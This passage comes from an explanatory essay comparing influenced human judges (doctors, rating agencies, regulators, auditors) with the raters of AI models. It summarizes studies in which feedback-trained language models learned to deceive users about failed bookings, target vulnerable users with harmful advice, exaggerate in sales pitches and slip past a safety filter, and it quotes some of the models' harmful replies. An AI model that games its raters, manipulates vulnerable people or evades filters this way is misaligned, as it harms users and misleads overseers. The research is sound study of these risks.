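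The patients didn't live measurably longer. The estimates rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than about 0.74 percentage points, which is 4.2 percent of the average rate. After a payment, doctors also began treating patients who were less likely to die, which alone should have lowered the death rate. Some benefits might appear only after the two years the study could follow. Medicare and its patients paid for the extra drugs that doctors prescribed after receiving a lunch.

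These doctors are trained professionals who care about their patients and have reputations to protect, and cheap meals still influenced their decisions. Most of their prescribing stayed the same, and the effect didn't last. The meals seem to have temporarily changed which drug came to mind, or how good a doctor thought it was, more than what she counted as good treatment. Companies therefore have to keep making payments. Among pairs of doctors and drugs with any payment, 29 percent had six or more over the five years. Someone who rates the same model's answers every working day never has months away from it for such an effect to fade.

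### When the judged party pays the judge

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors use the ratings for free, and the borrower pays for them. Agencies used to charge investors, but most switched in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied what happened when Standard & Poor's (S&P) began charging borrowers for ratings in 1974, as its competitor Moody's already did. Before the switch, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Ratings rose only for bonds that would bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. Some of the increase may have been justified, since agencies consider a borrower's private information only when the borrower pays them.

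More recent evidence comes from loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. In 2005, Disney had a $2.25 billion credit line of this kind. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost up to about $225,000 a year. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that when a downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, or 26 percent of the average. This cost should make no difference to agencies that judge only the risk. Agencies were especially reluctant to downgrade clients who could bring them more profit.

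One innocent explanation is that companies facing an expensive downgrade hide bad news from the agencies. Herpfer and Maturana tested this using a collapse in commodity prices, which everyone could see, and found the same pattern. It changed little from 2001 to 2016. Both big agencies eventually settled with the US government over their ratings of mortgage securities, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements weakened the pattern.

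The banks that made these loans seem to have understood the problem. They charged higher interest where a downgrade would cost the borrower more, and they were more likely to sell those loans. Later buyers, such as mutual funds, knew the least about the agencies' incentives and demanded much less compensation, so they lost the most.

### Why more judges can mean lower standards

More competition between rating agencies might make ratings worse, although many American politicians and regulators hoped it would improve them. The agencies are judges who compete for the business of the companies they judge, whereas in the drug-company game, rival sellers competed for one judge's approval.

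Suppose a rating agency can earn an extra $1 million by overrating a bond, with a 10 percent risk that investors find out and it loses all its future profits. If those profits are worth $15 million, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so the agency does better by rating the bond honestly. If a new agency then takes enough business to cut the first agency's future profits to $8 million, the expected loss falls to $0.8 million, and the first agency does better by overrating the bond.

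Ratings can also rise without dishonesty, through what economists call ratings shopping. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond one step too high or one step too low. A borrower that can use only one agency gets a fair rating on average. If it can ask two and publish the better result, its rating will be half a step too high on average, and with three agencies it will be three quarters of a step too high.

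Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch gained more share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, or one in nine after more detailed controls.

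The ratings also became less informative. They explained less of the variation in bond yields, which reflect how risky investors think a bond is, and they were worse at predicting default. In one estimate, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated "investment grade", or safer. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

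Becker and Milbourn think the main cause was that agencies had less future profit to lose. Ratings shopping can't explain much here, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all public corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the borrower pays. Shopping may matter more for complex securities, because issuers can prevent an agency from rating them by withholding information.

Bae, Kang and Wang dispute this finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). They found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries, which might have both attracted Fitch and raised ratings. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out this explanation, for example by using only the growth they could predict from Fitch's share in 1995. The effect of competition on corporate ratings is therefore uncertain. The evidence that agencies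 favour paying clients is stronger and doesn't depend on Fitch.

Competition seems to help in some related markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which ratings of insurance companies improved after S&P became the second agency to offer them, and other work in which competition had good effects on stock analysts. Investors who use analysts' advice pay for it indirectly and find out fairly soon whether it was right, whereas a bond may not fall due for ten or twenty years. Competition is more likely to keep judges honest when the people who rely on them choose them and can quickly see their mistakes.

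An AI model can't choose its raters, but its developer can. A developer that pays an outside evaluator and can hire a different one next time is in the position of a borrower shopping for a credit rating. The same shopping can happen inside a company. If engineers try several AI graders and keep the one that gives their model the best scores, the model will look better than it is, even if every grader is fair on average and nobody meant to cheat.

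### Regulatory capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that governments run it mainly for the industries' benefit. An essay in ProMarket (2021) explains his reasoning. A small group of producers can organize to lobby officials, pay for political campaigns and offer jobs to people leaving government. Consumers are far more numerous but know less about the rules and rarely organize, so politicians who respond to pressure will usually side with the producers.

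Also in ProMarket (2021), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter objects that Stigler treated an industry's benefit from a policy as a kind of proof that the industry had influenced it. A safety rule might help large companies by driving out small ones and still exist because the public wanted safer products. Moss and Carpenter add in their book chapter *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that capture varies in degree and kind, and that the weakness of the field's evidence has long been an open secret.

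The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose raters begin to prefer short answers soon after a developer releases a model that writes them. The model benefits from the change but may not have caused it, because the developer may have noticed the new taste first and trained the model to suit it.

Stigler's officials also knowingly help an industry because it can reward them, while a model has no campaign money or jobs to offer its raters. The law professor James Kwak's account fits AI better. He told ProMarket that many financial regulators before the 2008 crisis probably believed sincerely that deregulation was good for the public. He thinks regulators are more likely to accept an argument from people who seem to belong to their own group, have higher status, or know them socially. He calls this "cultural capture" and describes it as an outcome rather than a deliberate strategy.

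Kwak expects cultural capture when an industry looks like the future, the subject is very technical and no strong interest group argues the other side. AI oversight often meets all three conditions. He also recalls a financial regulator who said that 95 percent of his meetings were with banks and industry associations. An overseer who learns about a model's work mainly from the model's own explanations gets a similarly one-sided view. But Kwak admits that cultural capture is very hard to establish in any single case, so Carpenter's objection applies to his account too.

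### Who judges AI systems now

About 40 contractors rated answers for InstructGPT, which OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT and described in 2022. Large developers no longer use pools that small. Meta collected more than a million comparisons between answers for Llama 2 in 2023. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had dismissed about 500 of the roughly 1,500 people labelling data for its chatbot, Grok. Companies publish few such figures, and raters are only one of the groups whose judgment matters.

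| Judge | Number | What the judge loses by being wrong | How an AI system might shape the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Hundreds or thousands at a large developer | Pay or the job, if somebody checks | Daily contact with its answers |
| Users | Millions for a popular assistant | Some of the cost of a bad answer | Habits and expectations |
| Models that apply written principles | One or a few, which the developer runs many times | Nothing | Only if the developer retrains them or rewrites the principles |
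| The developer's staff | A small group | Reputation and the company's money | Summaries and analyses that it writes for them |

Raters mostly don't choose their own standards. Staff write guidelines on, for example, how to weigh accuracy against friendliness, and a thousand raters who follow the same guidelines faithfully apply nearly the same standard. A larger pool of raters is harder to persuade one by one, but an AI system that changed the views of the few people who write the guidelines would change all the ratings. The number of judges in the inequality may therefore be much smaller than the number of raters.

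This is even clearer when models do the judging. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to decide which of two answers is better. A judge with frozen parameters doesn't get used to flattery, however many answers it reads. But it repeats the same mistakes, and several such judges may share them, as in the study where nine models had about two effective votes. The standard changes when staff revise the principles. If they ask the current model to help draft the new version, or to explain why the old one gave poor results, the model can directly influence how the company judges its successor.

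Users are the closest to ordinary shoppers, although a model may learn to treat the most easily influenced of them differently. They have a reason to notice bad advice when they have to live with the consequences, but much less reason to be careful when they rate an answer. In Glaeser's third model, people learn less before they vote than before they buy something, because a single vote almost never decides anything. Likewise, one click on a thumbs-up button has almost no effect on the next AI model, so few users will check an answer before they click.

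Staff decide what goes in the raters' guidelines, which test results count and whether to release the model. Each of these decisions matters far more than any single rating, so by Glaeser's reasoning staff are the most valuable people to persuade. As models write more of the reports that staff read, staff also rely more on the models for information.

### How to check a small number of judges

Glaeser's second model leaves out an advantage of having a small group of judges. An employer can train forty or a thousand raters, pay them to be accurate and recheck their decisions, which nobody can do with a million shoppers.

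The best evidence that it works comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some never took them. Under the ordinary system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit.

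The regulator's existing rules had not kept auditors honest, because factories still chose and paid their auditors and hardly anyone checked the results. Under those rules, auditors had to recertify every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose their licences for inaccurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues randomly chose half of 473 factories for a new auditing system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the measurements on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The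 factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out how much they polluted.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Some non-randomized evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. The older rules show that rotation isn't enough when the judged party still picks the judge.

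A developer could copy most of this cheaply. If forty raters each judge 50 answers a day, rechecking a fifth of their 2,000 ratings would take eight more people working at the same speed. The developer could randomly choose which ratings to recheck and pay the raters according to their accuracy. Rechecking would be most useful where somebody can establish the right answer, for example by running a program or looking up a source. The engineers in Gujarat had instruments that measured pollution directly, but no instrument measures whether an essay is insightful. A second rater who uses the same assistant every day may also have picked up the same tastes as the first.

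Gujarat also had a regulator that was separate from the factories and wanted accurate readings. An AI developer usually owns the model, pays the raters and decides whether anyone rechecks their work. It has good reasons to want accurate ratings, since a model that only looks good may embarrass it later. But strict raters can also delay the product's release.

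## Experiments that train models on judges who can be gamed

Instead of paying and checking raters, a developer can train a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users are numerous and varied, which should make them harder to influence than a small panel, but some will reward bad answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such users.

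### Training on users' ratings

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot held thousands of conversations with simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers gave the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on this feedback and used the updated version in the next round, continuing until the ratings stopped rising.

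The experiment covered four settings, divided into 28 narrower ones such as gambling and hotel booking, and used about 128,000 different opening situations. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit or plan | Encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking tickets and hotels | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
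| Advice on trying something risky | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree with even extreme views |

The model mostly behaved well at first and could find better-rated answers only through random variation in what it wrote. It still learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds, and became more extreme as training went on. One simulated user was a pharmacist who wanted to sell medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. A trained model told her this was "more like a temporary loan" and advised her to keep the inventory in order so that nobody would notice. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

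In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad answers. That is reasonable for bookings, because no user could see that the tool had failed, but much less realistic for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of vulnerable and independent users. The model saw background notes, similar to a chatbot's memory of its customers, that described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice. It treated vulnerable users about as badly as when they made up a much larger share.

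### How personalization gets around varied tastes

A television campaign shows everybody the same ad, so an ad that delights 2 percent of viewers and repels the rest will fail. A chatbot can give a message like that only to the people who respond well to it. Suppose that vulnerable users rate a harmful answer 8 and an honest one 4, while other users rate a harmful answer 2 and an honest one 7. The table shows the average rating a model would get.

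| What the model does | All users vulnerable | Half vulnerable | 2 percent vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everyone honestly | 4.00 | 5.50 | 6.94 |
| Gives everyone harmful answers | 8.00 | 5.00 | 2.12 |
| Gives harmful answers only to vulnerable users | 8.00 | 7.50 | 7.02 |

When few users are vulnerable, giving everyone harmful answers severely hurts the model's ratings. Varied tastes therefore protect people from a model that gives everyone the same message, but they don't protect vulnerable users from a model that can identify them. The average gain from targeting those users is only 0.08 points, but a model can learn to do it without a large average gain. Williams and colleagues suggest, in a forum post of the same name, that the number of vulnerable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5 percent of its training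 text mentions the city. On a service with 10 million users, 2 percent is 200,000 people.

Varied tastes therefore add much less to k in the earlier inequality when a model can choose a different message for each person. This applies whether the model exploits people's weaknesses or changes their standards, but the experiment showed only exploitation.

Paid raters are better protected because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on the average rater. Williams and colleagues point out that this changes if raters chat with the model before they rate it, as they did in some of Anthropic's early data collection. A company's own staff may be even more exposed, because an assistant that drafts reports for the same few managers every week can learn what each one likes to read.

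Models already respond to personal information in a way that makes this plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages that invited them to agree with a simulated user. They counted agreement as inappropriate only if the user's claim called for correction. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. But a past conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long passage of unrelated analysis slightly lowered it. Some of the increase therefore seems to come from the presence of personal material, whether or not it describes the user.

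### How clear the clues were

One critic objected that the model in the therapy experiment didn't have to work out who was vulnerable, because the notes included this information. The critic thought the paper's title should have reflected this, and that the main lesson was to avoid using the same person as user and rater.

Micah Carroll, one of the lead researchers, conceded in a forum reply that labelling users as gullible was a poor choice the team had made early on. But he argued that the label probably made the harmful behaviour harder to learn, because safety-trained models tend to be more careful with users described as gullible. He said the label also didn't indicate how to respond, since these users gave high ratings only to encouragement and couldn't be persuaded to like honest advice. He added that the booking result didn't depend on singling out particular users, because none of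 them could see the tool fail.

Follow-up experiments support part of his reply. In one, the two kinds of user differed only in their favourite colour. The model learned that users who liked red were vulnerable and those who liked blue were not, and it learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the gullible label. So the word "gullible" did not cause the manipulation. But favourite colour still perfectly identified the vulnerable users, and real users have no such marker.

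In the most relevant follow-up, both kinds of user sent identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. Half the users were vulnerable. The model behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with them and 20 percent of those with other users. With the ratings in the example above, a harmful answer gains 4 points from a vulnerable user and loses 5 from anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is vulnerable is above 56 percent. If the model behaved harmfully toward exactly the users it classified as vulnerable, about 79 percent of those users were vulnerable. If only 2 percent of all users were vulnerable and the model made mistakes at the same rates, that figure would be about 7 percent, and honest answers would get better ratings.

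The 2 percent result therefore depends on having good clues. Carroll agreed that the team needed more experiments on how well models can identify vulnerable people through conversation alone. In another follow-up, the openings gave only faint clues, and the model struggled to tell users apart in one-turn conversations but had no trouble in two-turn ones. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation would have far more clues.

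### Why safety data and filters fell short

One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up to 75 percent of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the remedy had worked.

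The tests were also poor at detecting the problem in models trained without any remedy. The model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model, presumably because the tests didn't include the clues that set off its harmful behaviour. Reading the model's reasoning would have given only limited warning. When the researchers asked trained models to reason before answering, the models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. According to one set of notes, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user painfully. The model reasoned that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right" and recommended the drug anyway.

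The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but not always. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings, so the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter didn't recognize this as harmful.

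In the therapy setting, the filter flagged most of the harmful answers, and by the end it was rejecting almost every conversation. The model still became more harmful because it kept learning from the borderline answers that passed. Users rated the slightly more indulgent of these higher, and the model extended the pattern to answers far worse than any it had trained on. A developer would therefore have to check which acceptable answers users rate higher, as well as remove the unacceptable ones. The filter would have been more useful in the finished product, where it could have blocked most of the harmful therapy answers before users saw them.

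### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write text that an audience would choose. In their sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same electronics product. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, wrote down their thoughts and chose a pitch. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the customers had thought. They did the same with campaign statements for voters and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

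The table shows the variant's results for two small models. Each trained model competed against its untrained version, so 50 percent would mean no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
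| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, but most of the increases were small. The abstract reports a 6.3 percent rise in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and the 14 percent rise amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in a test of 1,024 products. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts with false claims, from about 17 to 49. Llama's posts became more accurate. When El and Zou replaced the customers' life stories with demographic facts such as age and income, misleading sales claims still rose on average, but false election claims didn't.

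Real people made choices similar to the simulated customers'. When shown pairs of product descriptions, they preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent). This shows that training made the descriptions more appealing, but not that false claims were the reason, since the checker found none in most of the descriptions.

The selection process differs from a real market in ways that affect the result in both directions. During training, both pitches came from the same model, so no rival had an interest in exposing a false claim. No customer received a watch case advertised as silicone, found that it was made of something else, and then returned it, left a bad review or sued. The experiment therefore rewarded appeal without most of the penalties for dishonesty that exist in a market. El and Zou expect that real users who can check claims might discourage some of the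 fabrication.

A real company gets much poorer feedback than El and Zou's method provides. The retailer in Lewis and Rao's example needed 1.7 million people to find out whether a campaign had any effect, while El and Zou's method got twenty verdicts on each pair of pitches immediately. A company that tested its advertisements on simulated customers could learn almost as quickly, which would remove one of the main limits on how well firms influence buyers. The experiment is good evidence that competing for an audience's choice can add pressure to exaggerate, but how much of the exaggeration would survive in a market depends on how quickly buyers can discover the truth.

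### Whether real raters are as easy to exploit

For a while, the best evidence from real people was a study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered questions about long stories or solved programming problems. Training on feedback made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. Williams and colleagues cited the study to support their own simulations.

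Carroll later helped to show that this support was weaker than it had seemed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code behind the study. In the story task, the program had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being correct.

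When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They reran only one of the original study's three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests on people. The shortened stories don't fully explain the original result, because when the newer model was trained with the stories still shortened, accuracy stayed close to chance but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. Chandna and colleagues still think that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that this incentive matters much less when the judge has enough information to recognize a right answer and the model has enough to find one.

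Large collections of human ratings also suggest that real raters favor agreement less than the simulated users did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to measure how strongly answers in three collections agreed with the user. They then took the rate at which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the rate at which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose the answers | All claims | Wrong claims about morals or relationships |
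|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining themselves as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Raters recruited in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement was harmless, because it appeared where the user was right. The last column is more worrying for developers who want to train on users' votes, because users on the public website clearly favoured agreement with wrong claims, while the recruited raters slightly preferred answers that agreed less. The collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of being a user, but they fit the critic's advice to keep the roles of user and rater separate.

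These experiments don't show how a much stronger model would behave. The largest model that Williams and colleagues trained had 27 billion parameters, and El and Zou's had about 8 billion. A stronger model might be better at spotting who is easy to please. It could also earn more approval honestly, as the improved accuracy in the corrected story task suggests.

### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

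If a model changed its raters' preferences, the developer might hope that the raters would notice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well people keep track of what they have just preferred. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, they saw the chosen answer on a new page and were asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice.

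The 50 participants failed to object to 91 percent of the swaps, and 39 of them missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why people link Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

This doesn't mean that people changed their minds in 91 percent of cases. Only 21 percent of the written reasons clearly drew on the swapped answer, while 34.5 percent still matched the person's original choice. Most of the rest were too vague to tell. Some people may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, but the effect for a developer is the same because nobody reports the problem.

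Wu then reversed some of the labels in a standard set of human ratings and trained reward models on the result. The reward signal, measured by the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, halved at about 16 percent reversed labels for one model and 33 percent for a larger one. Accuracy, the usual test, barely changed at lower error rates, falling by only 0.9 percentage points for the smaller model when 10 percent of the labels were reversed. With half reversed, picking the answer the reward model scored highest out of 64 was no better than picking one at random, yet the scores of the chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

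The first half of the study shows that raters can fail to notice a swap, but it doesn't show that swaps are common in their work, and Wu chose the error rates used in the second half. Mistakes of this kind do happen, however. A scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ratings, affected which answer counted as better in nearly half of all examples, and people found it only months after the collection's release.

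Random errors also weaken the reward, whereas a model that shaped all its raters in the same way would leave their labels consistent. A reward model trained on those labels would accurately predict new ratings from the same people. Given the choice-blindness result, the raters may also not remember that they ever preferred anything else.

AI judges have a different weakness from human judges. Wu told 15 models, in a neutral tone, that they had picked an answer they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time, far less often than people did. But when Wu correctly named their choice and urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91 percent of the time. Someone who can argue with an AI judge may therefore change its verdict within a conversation, even if its parameters are frozen. Developers can reduce this risk by not letting the model under test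 talk to its judge, although the model's answer could contain the same kind of argument.

The wording of an AI judge's instructions also matters. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. They had picked values that seemed likely to encourage flattery. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasized these values. The difference was modest, and it came from the developer's side of the process.

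### Whether any judge's standards changed

None of these experiments shows a lasting change in a judge's standards. The simulated users and customers were language models with fixed parameters, and they began each conversation afresh, so they couldn't have shown one. Williams and colleagues called what their models learned "feedback gaming" because "tampering" suggested a deeper and more lasting change in what people value.

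Their advice setting comes closest to shaping. The chatbot could persuade a user to try something risky, and users who tried it enjoyed themselves and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to influence a user early to get better ratings later, as in the two-step example from learning theory. But it did so by changing what users did and how they felt, without changing their idea of a good answer. The researchers admit that rewarding harmful actions in this way was unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where the incentive should be stronger according to learning theory, and found no significant increase in harm. Training was so unstable at that length that the result is weak evidence either way.

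Earlier choice-blindness research on other subjects, which Wu cites, gives the best hint of a more lasting effect. When experimenters swapped people's choices between photographs of faces, it influenced which faces they preferred later. In a study of political attitudes, secretly reversing people's survey answers shifted how they intended to vote. An assistant that summarized a rater's past feedback inaccurately might have a similar effect on the rater's next judgments. Wu's raters took part only once, so the study can't show whether their preferences drifted. No experiment in this section tested whether training would teach a model to cause that drift.

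## How users and developers respond to flattering assistants

The simulated users in those experiments had to keep talking to whichever chatbot the researchers gave them. Real users can switch to another assistant, and a developer can withdraw a model. In the earlier inequality, both shorten D, the time during which a system benefits from having changed its judges. But users only leave an assistant if something about it bothers them, and many people enjoy flattery.

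### Whether users want more flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how flattery affects a wide range of choices. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger, how much to invest in a fund or how much tax somebody owed. Most decisions involved real money. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with a standard assistant, or a chat with a more sycophantic one instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning.

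Even the standard assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic version. Yet the standard assistant moved the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, about a fifth of the gap between such people who had no chat. If they had taken its considerations at face value, they would have ended up further apart. With the more sycophantic assistant, the gap was about the same as with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push people apart.

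The most likely explanation is that the assistant also gave people useful information. When a task had a correct answer, participants came closer to it after talking to the standard assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, just as they might take "it was fine" as a warning from a friend who praises every restaurant. Choices also converged more among people who used AI tools at least weekly, as we would expect if this explanation is right, although frequent users may also differ from other people in other ways.

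After each chat, participants rated the assistant and said whether they wanted to use it again for a later decision. They didn't know which version they had talked to, or whether it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or its newer GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
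| Wanted the same assistant again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |

People therefore didn't want more flattery than the standard assistant already gave them, but they hardly minded it. The drop of 1.5 points is only weakly significant, and a company that made its assistant this much more sycophantic would probably lose few customers over it. This is good evidence that users aren't pushing companies towards more flattery, but much weaker evidence that they would punish a company for supplying it.

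Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies to see what companies supply. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the standard assistant, and all were less sycophantic than the exaggerated version. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

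If competition were steadily increasing sycophancy, this comparison should have shown some sign of it. But it covers only a model's first reply, on decisions of the kind economists study. It can't detect flattery that builds up over a long conversation or depends on what a chatbot remembers about its user. It also leaves out models and updates that companies had already withdrawn, which may include the most sycophantic ones.

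### Why another study seems to disagree

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people each described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that took either their side or the opposing one.

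People felt about 25 percent more in the right after talking to the approving chatbot than after talking to the disapproving one, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated the approving chatbot's answers 9 percent higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more willing to return to it with similar questions.

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from their different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues made their approving chatbot about as sycophantic as leading commercial models. Conlon and Schwardmann made their standard assistant resemble commercial products and compared it with a more flattering one.

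| Study | Less sycophantic assistant | More sycophantic assistant | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of what the user did | Similar to commercial models | The more sycophantic one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to commercial models | Well above commercial models | The less sycophantic one, slightly |

Both results make sense if most people like roughly as much flattery as they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be close to users' "bliss point", the level they like best. A company whose model flattered users much less or much more than that might lose customers.

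The baselines also affect what each study can show about harm. On the seven-point scale that Cheng and colleagues used, people's sense of being right averaged about 4.2 after talking to the disapproving chatbot and 5.2 after talking to the approving one. The experiments had no group without a chatbot, so they can't show how much of this gap came from the approving chatbot raising people's ratings and how much from the disapproving one lowering them. If people would have rated themselves 5.2 without any chat, for example, the approving chatbot had no effect. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because people often read answers meant to be neutral as approval.

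The tasks may also explain some of the difference. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number, but someone who has fallen out with her sister may also want to feel like a good person. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have stronger effects on choices that involve people's identity. Their participants were also less interested in talking to an AI about moral decisions than about other decisions.

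Another difference is that each of their participants used both versions of the assistant over about an hour, and could notice that one agreed more readily. Participants in the other study heard from only one adviser. Those who heard from the sycophantic one often called it "objective" or "fair", although it would have taken their side whatever they had done.

One experiment suggests that people do not allow for flattery. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval influenced them just as much. They may have doubted its competence without realizing that it was biased in their favour. If so, general scepticism about AI would protect users less than knowing that it tends to agree with them.

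Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, while Conlon and Schwardmann find no sign that market forces are making it worse. Both can be right, because the risk of losing users pushes companies towards the amount of flattery that users enjoy, which may be more than is good for them. In the theory of competing providers, competition protects a user who picks the assistant that serves her best, but after a quarrel with her sister she might pick the one that says she was right. As Cheng and Reshidi showed, a company can even flatter users to stop them from leaving.

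### How users rate conversations that may harm them

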